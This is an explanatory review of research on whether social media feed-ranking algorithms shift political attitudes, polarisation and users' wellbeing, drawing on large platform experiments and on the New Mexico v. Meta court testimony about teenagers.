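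The best-supported claim is that recommenders supply harmful material to people already drawn or vulnerable to it. It fits the small group who watch most of YouTube's extremist videos, teenagers on Instagram who feel bad about their bodies, and adults who look for children to contact. An average over all users can easily hide such groups, as Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* argues. YouTube's recommender may even offer committed extremists milder videos than they would choose themselves. The evidence from TikTok and Instagram shows no sign of a similar effect for teenagers who linger on videos about self-harm.

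## Do feed algorithms change political attitudes?

Almost everyone with a social media account sees some politics in their feed. Researchers have run several large experiments to test whether the way platforms rank political posts changes what people think. Some measure opinions on particular issues. Many also measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other side. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). If Maya gives her own party 80 and the other party 30, the gap is 50 degrees.

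### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In the largest experiments, run around the 2020 American presidential election, Meta and outside academics changed the feeds of users who agreed to take part. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the academics chose the questions, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

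The main experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December, some had a chronological feed while the others kept the ranked one. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked and commented less. On Facebook, the share of posts in their feeds from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and posts from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so people saw more from sources in between.

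The researchers found no significant change in participants' affective polarisation, opinions on issues, political knowledge or turnout. In a blog post on the results, tecunningham (2023) calculated that the estimated effects on affective polarisation were all smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about the same size. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 51% of it.

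Other experiments in the project changed one kind of post at a time. In one, about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw far less political news. Their knowledge of current events was also 0.07 standard deviations lower, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Another experiment cut posts from like-minded friends, groups and Pages by about a third. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment that removed political adverts for six weeks before the election. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

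In the most recent study, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues showed people about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. They found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content. Most users had seen little of it to begin with.

Political posts also made up only about 14% of what the comparison group saw on Facebook, so even a large change to those posts left most of the feed unchanged. The participants used Facebook heavily, though. In the reshare experiment, the comparison group spent 73% more time on it each day than the average American user.

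The chronological feed in the experiment was also a fairly poor substitute for Facebook's ranking. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that Facebook's pool of posts makes sense only with some ranking, because it includes everything from every group a person has joined. A different ranking might have had other effects.

### Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta changed the ranked feed used as the comparison by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. The published study of the chronological feed didn't report these measures. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

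They estimated, using a separate dataset from Meta, that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between early November 2020 and early March 2021. The original study had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures could explain nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. The share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed was about 59% of the share in the chronological feed. If the measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been about 78% of the chronological feed's (59 ÷ 0.76), which is still lower. The true figure could be quite different, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and the emergency measures covered only part of the experiment. Meta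 hasn't published the exact dates and effects of most of the measures.

The dispute bears more on the findings about what people saw than on those about their attitudes. If the emergency measures had hidden an effect on attitudes by removing misinformation, removing even more of it should have changed attitudes. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed far more and found no change. But the measures may have changed the feed in other ways, and nobody outside Meta can check.

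### Switching X's ranking on and off

Meta's experiments took the ranked feed away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the reverse, moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

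At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers analysed these groups separately, comparing people who had to switch with people who stayed where they were. The table shows the effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Switching the ranked feed on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
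| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranked feed on moved some opinions to the right. For example, 41% of those who switched to it had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20%. These effects are small by the usual standard, but several times larger than the smallest effect on affective polarisation that the Meta experiments could reliably detect.

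Several of the individual results were only just significant, and a study with many outcomes will produce some such results by chance. The combined measure is more convincing because, if ranking had no effect, a difference that large would turn up in about four of every 1,000 experiments. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

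Switching the ranked feed off didn't move opinions back to the left. This comparison had about three times as many participants as the one that tested switching the feed on, and it should have been large enough to detect a reversal of 0.12 SD.

### The accounts people had followed

Suppose Maya has always used the chronological feed. She switches to the ranked one, sees posts by a political activist she had never heard of, and follows that activist. If she later switches back, the activist's posts will still appear. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may have followed dozens of accounts this way. Turning off ranking for that person stops the suggestions of new accounts, but posts from the accounts they already follow will keep appearing.

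Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this in the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD), especially conservative activists (0.18 SD), but not liberal accounts. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

The researchers also checked what participants would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3 to 15 points, because few participants installed the browser extension that recorded their feeds. But there was no such difference before the experiment, as there would have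 been if the two groups had started out following different people.

Following new accounts helps explain why opinions didn't move back. It explains less fully why they moved in the first place, since people with the ranked feed were also seeing posts from accounts they didn't follow throughout. The two groups may also differ in other ways. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

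### Moving hostile posts up or down

Swapping one feed for another changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed users more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed exposure to only one kind of post.

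The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model checked for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The software counted a political post as polarising if it expressed at least four of them. About a third of the political posts met this standard, making up 10.6% of everything participants saw.

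The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the software changed nobody's feed. For the next seven, it pushed polarising posts far down some people's feeds and showed other people extra polarising posts that matched their own politics. Each of these two groups had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
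|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the comparison group | 727 | 529 |
| Change in polarising posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Plausible range | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both ranges come close to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the two experiments had opposite effects, as the researchers had predicted, and surveys inside the feed found similar changes. People who saw fewer polarising posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this had faded by the final survey. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

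Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the change with about three years' rise in hostility between American parties. They didn't measure whether it lasted, because participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. They showed that a platform could change people's warmth towards the other party by ranking these posts differently, but they didn't test X's own ranking against an alternative. Whether X's ranking makes people colder towards the other party depends on how many such posts it adds.

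The change had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but a company could care about a loss too small for this experiment to detect.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

On X and Facebook, outside researchers have to work with whatever ranking the company runs. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone build a feed. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) used this to compare three feeds over eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, with 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans.

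One group had a chronological feed. A second had a feed that Brady's team designed to imitate the engagement-based ranking of the large platforms. The third had a "diversified extremity" feed, which also used predicted engagement but reduced the influence of people who post constantly and ranked toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher.

The engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and more politics than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* puts these increases at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower figure for political posts alone, 57.3% after the election. The diversified feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one. It also had slightly fewer constructive posts,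 although it was supposed to promote them, partly because engagement-based ranking favoured posts that combined a reasoned argument with outrage.

People with the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. They also underestimated how acceptable other users found toxic posts, which the researchers hadn't expected. Brady suggests they saw so many people arguing with toxic posts that they assumed most of the network disapproved.

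The experiment provides weaker evidence about participants' own hostility than about their perceptions of other people's, because their own hostility was not a main outcome. Brady's team originally planned to make it one, but referees warned that the sample was too small. One pointed out that the study could reliably detect effects of 0.10 SD, whereas an earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found effects on affective polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD. The team replaced it with perceptions of other people's hostility and measured participants' own feelings as an additional outcome. According to a referee's summary of the results, the chronological feed reduced participants' own animosity.

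The feeds had no significant effect on which posts people liked, shared or wrote. But people so rarely engaged with hostile or political posts that the data could rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50 to 70% or a doubling. Bluesky's users also lean left, so a feed there may contain few posts that would change how much a Democrat likes Republicans.

### Which political accounts get a boost?

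A feed can influence opinion by giving one side more attention, even if it doesn't make people dislike the other side. Well before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company ran an experiment on two million users that compared how far politicians' tweets reached in ranked and chronological feeds. Ranking gave the mainstream right the bigger boost in six of the seven countries studied.

The X experiment in 2023 also found a tilt to the right, but its size depends on the measure. Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed. These are the shares of each type, before adjusting for differences between users:

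| | Chronological | Ranked | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 | +3% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.5 | +17% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +3.2 | +25% |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.6 | +31% |
| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% | −4.8 | −56% |
| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% | −1.9 | −59% |

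Ranking increased the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal posts, in both percentage points and relative terms. Among activists, liberals gained more in percentage points, but conservatives gained more in relative terms. Liberal news outlets lost more percentage points than conservative ones, though both lost a similar proportion of their share. The ranked feed still had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, so X's feed leaned left even though its ranking favoured the right.

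The answer also depends on whose feeds researchers examine. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds and from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and independents. An audit that used only conservative accounts would find very little amplification.

Comparing the two feeds may understate the total effect of ranking, because earlier ranking has influenced whom people follow. These figures also don't explain the tilt to the right. It could arise because conservative posts get more replies and likes, because of something specific in X's code, or both. The ranked posts had almost five times as many likes on average (13,212 compared with 2,781), so popularity clearly matters. Ranking also boosted Musk's own posts in 2023, but there was a similar tilt under the previous owners, so his arrival can't be the whole explanation.

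Another part of the 2020 project examined political news links among 208 million American Facebook users. According to Iyer, it compared the people who could have seen a link, those who saw it, and those who clicked on it or reacted. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less at each stage. The comparison includes the choices of users and their friends as well as Facebook's ranking, so it can't show how much of the separation the ranking caused. Groups and Pages had more politically uniform audiences than posts from friends.

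### Fitting the results together

The X experiment is the best evidence on why Meta's experiments found no effect on political attitudes. Meta's experiments switched ranking off, while the first half of the X study switched it on and found an effect. They also differed in platform, year and election, and any of these four differences could explain the different results. But the second half of the X study switched ranking off on the same platform, in the same weeks and with the same survey as the first half, and it also found no effect. The direction of the switch is therefore a likely explanation. Confirming this would require switching ranking on for Facebook or Instagram users who had never had it, which would be hard because nearly every user now has.

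The effect probably also depends on the platform. About half of the posts in participants' feeds on X were political, compared with about one in seven on Facebook. X's ranking also replaced many posts by news organisations with posts by activists and entertainers. A platform that boosted activists on both sides equally might not change average opinion, even if it influenced many people.

Affective polarisation didn't change when people on Facebook, Instagram or X switched in either direction between ranked and chronological feeds. It did change when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts. Milli and colleagues had also found that people felt worse about the other side after reading the political tweets Twitter's ranking selected, but those were immediate reactions. Feelings about a party build up over many years and are more settled than opinions about a current court case or a foreign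 leader. An ordinary change of feed may alter the number of hostile posts too little to shift those feelings.

Comparing Piccardi's two-degree effect with Meta's results requires converting it to standard deviations. According to tecunningham, the gap in warmth between American parties grew by about 25 degrees, or roughly 1.1 SD, between 1978 and 2020, which makes two degrees about 0.09 SD. The conversion is rough, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, but an effect of that size on affective polarisation would have been easy to detect in Meta's much larger samples. Larger and longer tests may find smaller effects, however. When another team gave 9,386 people either alternative rankings or an unaltered feed for six months in 2024, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of only 0.03 SD.

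Experiments in which people leave a platform should avoid the problem of followed accounts, since people stop seeing those too. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments as evidence for their explanation. In the 2020 project, people who deactivated Facebook for six weeks before the election were somewhat less likely to report voting for Trump, but the result didn't meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. In the other experiment, people who left Facebook for a month in 2018 scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarisation.

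The 2018 result is weaker than it looks. As tecunningham points out, the index included a question on how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would change what news people saw even if their feelings stayed the same. Without that question, the effect was about half as large and no longer significant. The two questions about warmth towards the parties showed no significant change.

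### What an experiment on individuals can't detect

Like company A/B tests, these experiments miss any effect that reaches both groups. For example, if ranking makes politicians more hostile, people with a chronological feed still see that hostility on television.

A simple model makes the problem clear. Let d be the effect of a person's own feed on their polarisation, and s the effect of everyone else having that feed. In a small experiment, nearly everyone outside it keeps the ranked feed, so both groups experience s:

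- ranked group: d + s
- chronological group: s
- difference between them: d

If d is 0.02 SD and s is 0.30 SD, ranking has raised polarisation by 0.32 SD in total, but the experiment finds an effect of only 0.02 SD. A larger sample would only make the estimate of d more precise. The experiment would still measure only d if s were negative, for instance because a ranked feed helped moderate campaigns find supporters.

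The experiments also cover only weeks or months of adult life, so they can't measure how political views are affected by ten years of use, or by having a ranked feed from the age of 13. After allowing for differences like these, tecunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 to 20 times what Meta's experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 SD, which the experiments could easily have missed, would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. The multiplier is a personal estimate, but even a much lower one would mean that the experiments can't settle whether social media has had a large effect on society.

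Other evidence makes a very large effect less likely. Polarisation in the United States had been rising for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries adopted the same platforms without a similar rise. Partisan television and radio also reach huge American audiences. From this, tecunningham concludes that social media probably isn't responsible for most of the increase. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of polarisation.

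These trends are a better guide to society-wide effects than the feed experiments, but they can't isolate the effect of ranking. They are based on comparisons of people and countries with more or less access to the internet or social media, and much of the American data comes from before most feeds were ranked. A platform could learn more by changing the ranking for whole regions or countries at different times, so that politicians, journalists and voters in each place all had feeds ranked the same way. Researchers could then compare the places, although they would have far fewer places to compare than the feed experiments had users, and political news would still cross borders.

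## Does engagement-based ranking harm wellbeing?

Most researchers who study social media and wellbeing compare people who spend more or less time on it, or take a whole platform away from them. These studies test whether social media makes people unhappy, not whether engagement-based ranking does. Someone who deletes Instagram stops seeing the posts its software picks for her, but she also loses her messages, her notifications, the like counts under her photos and other people's holiday photos. If she feels better a month later, any of these changes could be the reason.

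Ranking could harm wellbeing in two ways. It could pick posts that upset people, or posts they like so much that they scroll when they should be asleep. In the second case, ranking would deserve only part of the blame for the extra hours, because notifications may also increase the time people spend. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court cites an internal Meta presentation from May 2020 in which an arrow runs from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent", so Meta's staff evidently thought that notifications affected how long people stayed.

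### Paying people to leave

Economists have measured the effect of whole platforms by paying people to give them up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow recruited nearly 1,700 Americans who were willing to leave Facebook for four weeks for $102 or less, then paid a random group to do it before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, but they knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

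A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 participants, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared happiness, depression and anxiety in people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and people who did so for only the first week.

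| Change | Improvement in wellbeing or emotional state |
|---|---|
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 SD |
| Five extra weeks off Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 SD |
| Five extra weeks off Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 SD |

These effects are small, but they are averages that may include many people whom Facebook or Instagram didn't harm. The improvement from leaving Facebook seemed to come from people over 35, and the improvement from leaving Instagram from women under 25. Allcott and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

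These numbers could be too high because participants knew they had left, and many had probably heard that leaving is good for you. The weeks before an American election may also be an unusually bad time to read Facebook. The numbers could also be too low, because six weeks may not be long enough to undo years of use, and participants' friends were still online. The participants were adults, so we can't tell from these experiments what would happen to a 13-year-old.

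### Facebook before the News Feed

Facebook's early history lets researchers study the arrival of a platform and separate the effect of social media from that of ranking fairly well. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two years or so. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook reached each college with surveys of students' health. It compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. If, for example, symptoms rose by 0.10 SD at the first group of colleges and by 0.02 SD at the second, the estimated effect would be the difference, 0.08 SD. This works as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

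Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect was largest among students who seemed more likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or were overweight.

Facebook had already reached most American colleges when it launched its News Feed in September 2006. For much of the period that produced this result, students browsed one another's profiles and no software ranked posts for them. Social media can therefore do harm without engagement-based ranking. The effect was about as large as that of leaving Facebook in 2018, when its feed was heavily ranked. The students, outcomes and product were all different, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking adds nothing. But it does make it harder to attribute the whole effect of leaving Facebook to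 its algorithm, since a version without one did similar damage.

### Habit and self-control

Ranking might matter more for how long people stay on a platform. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tracked how much time about 2,000 Americans spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They averaged about two and a half hours a day. The researchers offered some of them $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks.

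People cut back by 56 minutes a day while they were being paid to use the apps less. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group. This is good evidence of habit, meaning that using an app now makes a person more likely to use it later. If each day's use depended only on what people wanted that day, the gap should have closed as soon as the payments ended.

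Other participants got a tool that let them set daily limits on their own use. They weren't paid to use it and could ignore it if they were happy with their habits. Those given the tool used the apps for 22 minutes less per day over 12 weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined these results with a model of choice and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 47 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours on it.

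The 31% estimate depends on the model, but the response to the limits doesn't. That response means a company can't assume users wanted to spend every minute they spent on its app. The experiment didn't vary the ranking, so it doesn't show how many of the unwanted minutes a chronological feed would prevent.

### Preferring that a platform didn't exist

People can also willingly use an app that they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much the students would want if most other students at their university deactivated too.

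| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The first row implies that users value the apps highly, but the second suggests that much of this value comes from avoiding being left out. An economist who looked only at how much people would have to be paid to leave would conclude that the apps improve welfare when they actually reduce it.

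The students may have been guessing, since few of them have experienced a campus without Instagram. But if they were right, the experiments that pay scattered individuals to leave understate what people would gain if their friends left too. Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who has done most to popularise the case against social media, emphasises this point about teenagers, because a girl who gives up Instagram while her friends stay on it may become lonely.

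### Changing what people see

Experiments that change the feed while people keep using the platform come closer to testing the effects of ranking. In January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The words people post are a poor measure of mood, because someone may write less cheerfully to fit in with a gloomy feed. Many users were angry to learn that Facebook had experimented on them without asking.

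Newer studies asked people directly how they felt. Milli's audit of Twitter and Piccardi's experiment on X both found that the choice of posts changed how angry and sad people felt, though in Piccardi's experiment the difference had disappeared by the final survey. So ranking clearly affects how people feel while they read. It is much less certain that these momentary feelings add up to anything like depression, and the disappearance of the difference in Piccardi's experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

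Instagram tested hiding like counts, which many people blamed for teenagers' anxiety. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that the company saw no change in overall wellbeing. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of ranking, in which teenagers use different feeds for several months and researchers then measure depression and sleep. Meta could easily run one, and it has reason to, since an internal presentation from June 2023, quoted by the New Mexico court, described "teen ranking" as "especially driven by engagement terms".

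### Problematic use

Most users might be fine while a minority can't stop. Researchers call use problematic when a person finds it hard to control and it interferes with sleep, study, work or relationships. Estimates of how many people have this problem depend heavily on what researchers count as problematic.

| Source | Who | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook researchers, 2019 | American Facebook users | Serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that users blamed on Facebook, plus a lack of control | 3.1% |
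| Internal Instagram presentation, August 2022 | Teenagers who used the app in a given week | Behaviour associated with problematic use | 18.3% |
| The same Instagram presentation | Teenagers who used the app in a given week | Late-night use at times "likely displacing sleep for most people" | 7.4% |

The first figure comes from *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019), which called it an upper bound. The other two come from the New Mexico court's findings.

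The Instagram figures come from a week of observed behaviour rather than self-reports. The 18.3% refers to teenagers who behaved in ways that tend to go with problematic use, though some of them may have been perfectly happy. The 7.4% is a narrower claim and harder to dismiss.

New Mexico's lawyers told a jury that one in three teenagers had experienced problematic use of Meta's platforms (Lee, 2026, *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms*). A Meta safety executive told a jury in Tennessee that she couldn't rule out addiction to Instagram but had seen evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). The choice of term matters less than it might seem, since a teenager who sleeps five hours because she can't put her phone down has a problem whether or not it meets a clinical definition.

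### The dispute about teenagers

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that a "great rewiring" of childhood between about 2010 and 2015 caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. He says smartphones and social media replaced time with friends, cut into sleep and broke up attention, and that girls suffered more because they spent more time on apps built around appearance and approval. The psychologist Jean Twenge makes a similar case from American surveys, in which depression began rising soon after 2010.

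Twenge told the New Mexico court that several kinds of evidence all link social media use to depression. She said that depression rose at the population level as teenagers spent more time on social media, that most studies that follow individuals find that use leads to depression, and that people who cut back in experiments become less lonely and depressed. She argued, in effect, that each kind of evidence has different weaknesses.

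Trends over time are the weakest evidence of harm, because so much else changed. *Social Media Not Proven To Harm Mental Health, Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a statistics expert for Meta said the state's key witness had overlooked factors such as wider access to mental health care. Even within New Mexico, the trend depends on which years are compared. The court noted that persistent sadness or hopelessness among high school students was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013, but the New Mexico Department of Health (2024) pointed out that the 2023 figure, 37%, was the lowest since 2017. Teenagers kept using social media during those years.

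The sceptics mostly come from psychology too. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in thousands of defensible ways and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Candice Odgers reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature*, in a piece filed as evidence in a lawsuit (Sieff, 2024, *Declaration of Adam Sieff*). She calls his account a tale "searching for evidence" and thinks the causation often runs the other way, with troubled teenagers using social media more, or differently. She also cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and wellbeing, but it covered only people aged 15 and over, so it offers little evidence about the younger girls Haidt worries about most.

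Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues responded to the 0.4% figure by looking only at girls' social media use, which had a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.20 with poor mental health. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.20 explains 4%. Other researchers get similar numbers. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, whether and when 365 adolescents had started using social media explained about 1% to 5% of the variation in their symptoms.

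Researchers disagree about the experiments in much the same way. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson lists several sceptical reviews in *Declaration of Christopher Ferguson* (2024). One review combined 27 experiments and found that using less social media had an average benefit of about 0.09 SD, which wasn't statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues found an effect of almost exactly the same size in 2018 and reported it as an improvement. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that the review's average combined experiments lasting a day or so, when people may just be missing their phones, with experiments lasting weeks.

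Studies that follow the same teenagers for years are more informative than trends or single surveys. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne to test whether social media use in one year predicted problems in the next. They adjusted for the previous year's depression, anxiety, bullying, sleep, parental support and social media use, among other things.

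| More than 2 hours a day compared with less than 1 | Extra cases per 100 a year later | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| High depressive symptoms, ages 12–18 | 6.3 | 2.7 to 9.9 |
| Poor wellbeing, ages 12–18 | 4.9 | 1.1 to 8.6 |
| High depressive symptoms, girls aged 12–13 | 10.8 | 2.7 to 18.9 |

The researchers found no clear overall pattern for self-harm, and their overall results for anxiety were inconclusive. They adjusted for earlier depression, which answers much of the objection that unhappy teenagers use social media more. But something that changed between surveys, such as a falling-out with friends, could still cause both heavier use and depression. Participants estimated their own use, and 79% had missing data that the researchers filled in statistically. The study is still respectable evidence of a modest harm, and it is harder to dismiss than the surveys the two camps usually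 argue about.

Official bodies have reached different conclusions from this research. The US National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024) concluded that research didn't support the claim that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population, though it described plausible harms and benefits for individuals. The US health department's *Surgeon General’s Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026) recommends action now as a precaution, arguing that there is enough evidence of possible harm that children shouldn't have to wait for proof. It acknowledges that it isn't a systematic review, that the evidence is mostly observational and that the findings are mixed. The post of surgeon general was vacant when the warning was issued, as The Star reported in *A vacant surgeon general’s office issues a warning about screen time* (2026).

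A reader could accept both documents, since one covers what research has established and the other covers what to do in the meantime. The 2026 advisory also lists "algorithmic feeds", infinite scrolling and autoplay among the features that make screen use most likely to harm children. The evidence it summarises is nearly all about screen time, so it doesn't show how much of the harm the feeds cause.

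### The 21% estimate in New Mexico

In May 2026, Zachary Ward, who teaches health decision science at Harvard, told the New Mexico court that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern wouldn't have one if it weren't for social media. That was one in ten of all young people that age, which implies that nearly half had a concern. For particular problems, the share he attributed to social media ranged from 15% for sleeping less than eight hours to 40% for disordered eating among middle school pupils.

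The data came from the state's 2023 *Youth Risk and Resiliency Survey*, which covers public middle and high schools. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and also drew on published research. He then calculated how far the risk would fall if he could "remove social media exposure", as he put it in testimony reported by KANW's *New Mexico Department of Justice rests case in second phase of Meta* (2026), without testing this on teenagers who had actually given it up.

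Epidemiologists call the result an attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (observed cases − cases expected without the exposure) ÷ observed cases

Here is an invented school of 1,000 pupils that produces the same answer:

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Light users | 130 | 370 | 500 |

If the heavy users had the light users' risk, 130 of them would be depressed instead of 200. That would be 70 fewer cases out of 330, or 21%.

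Now suppose social media has no effect, but depressed pupils turn to it for company, so that 61% of them become heavy users compared with 45% of everyone else. The table would be identical. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these two schools, however many pupils it includes. Young, McCain and colleagues analysed the national counterpart of New Mexico's survey in *Frequent Social Media Use and Experiences with Bullying Victimization* and said that the survey can't establish cause or direction.

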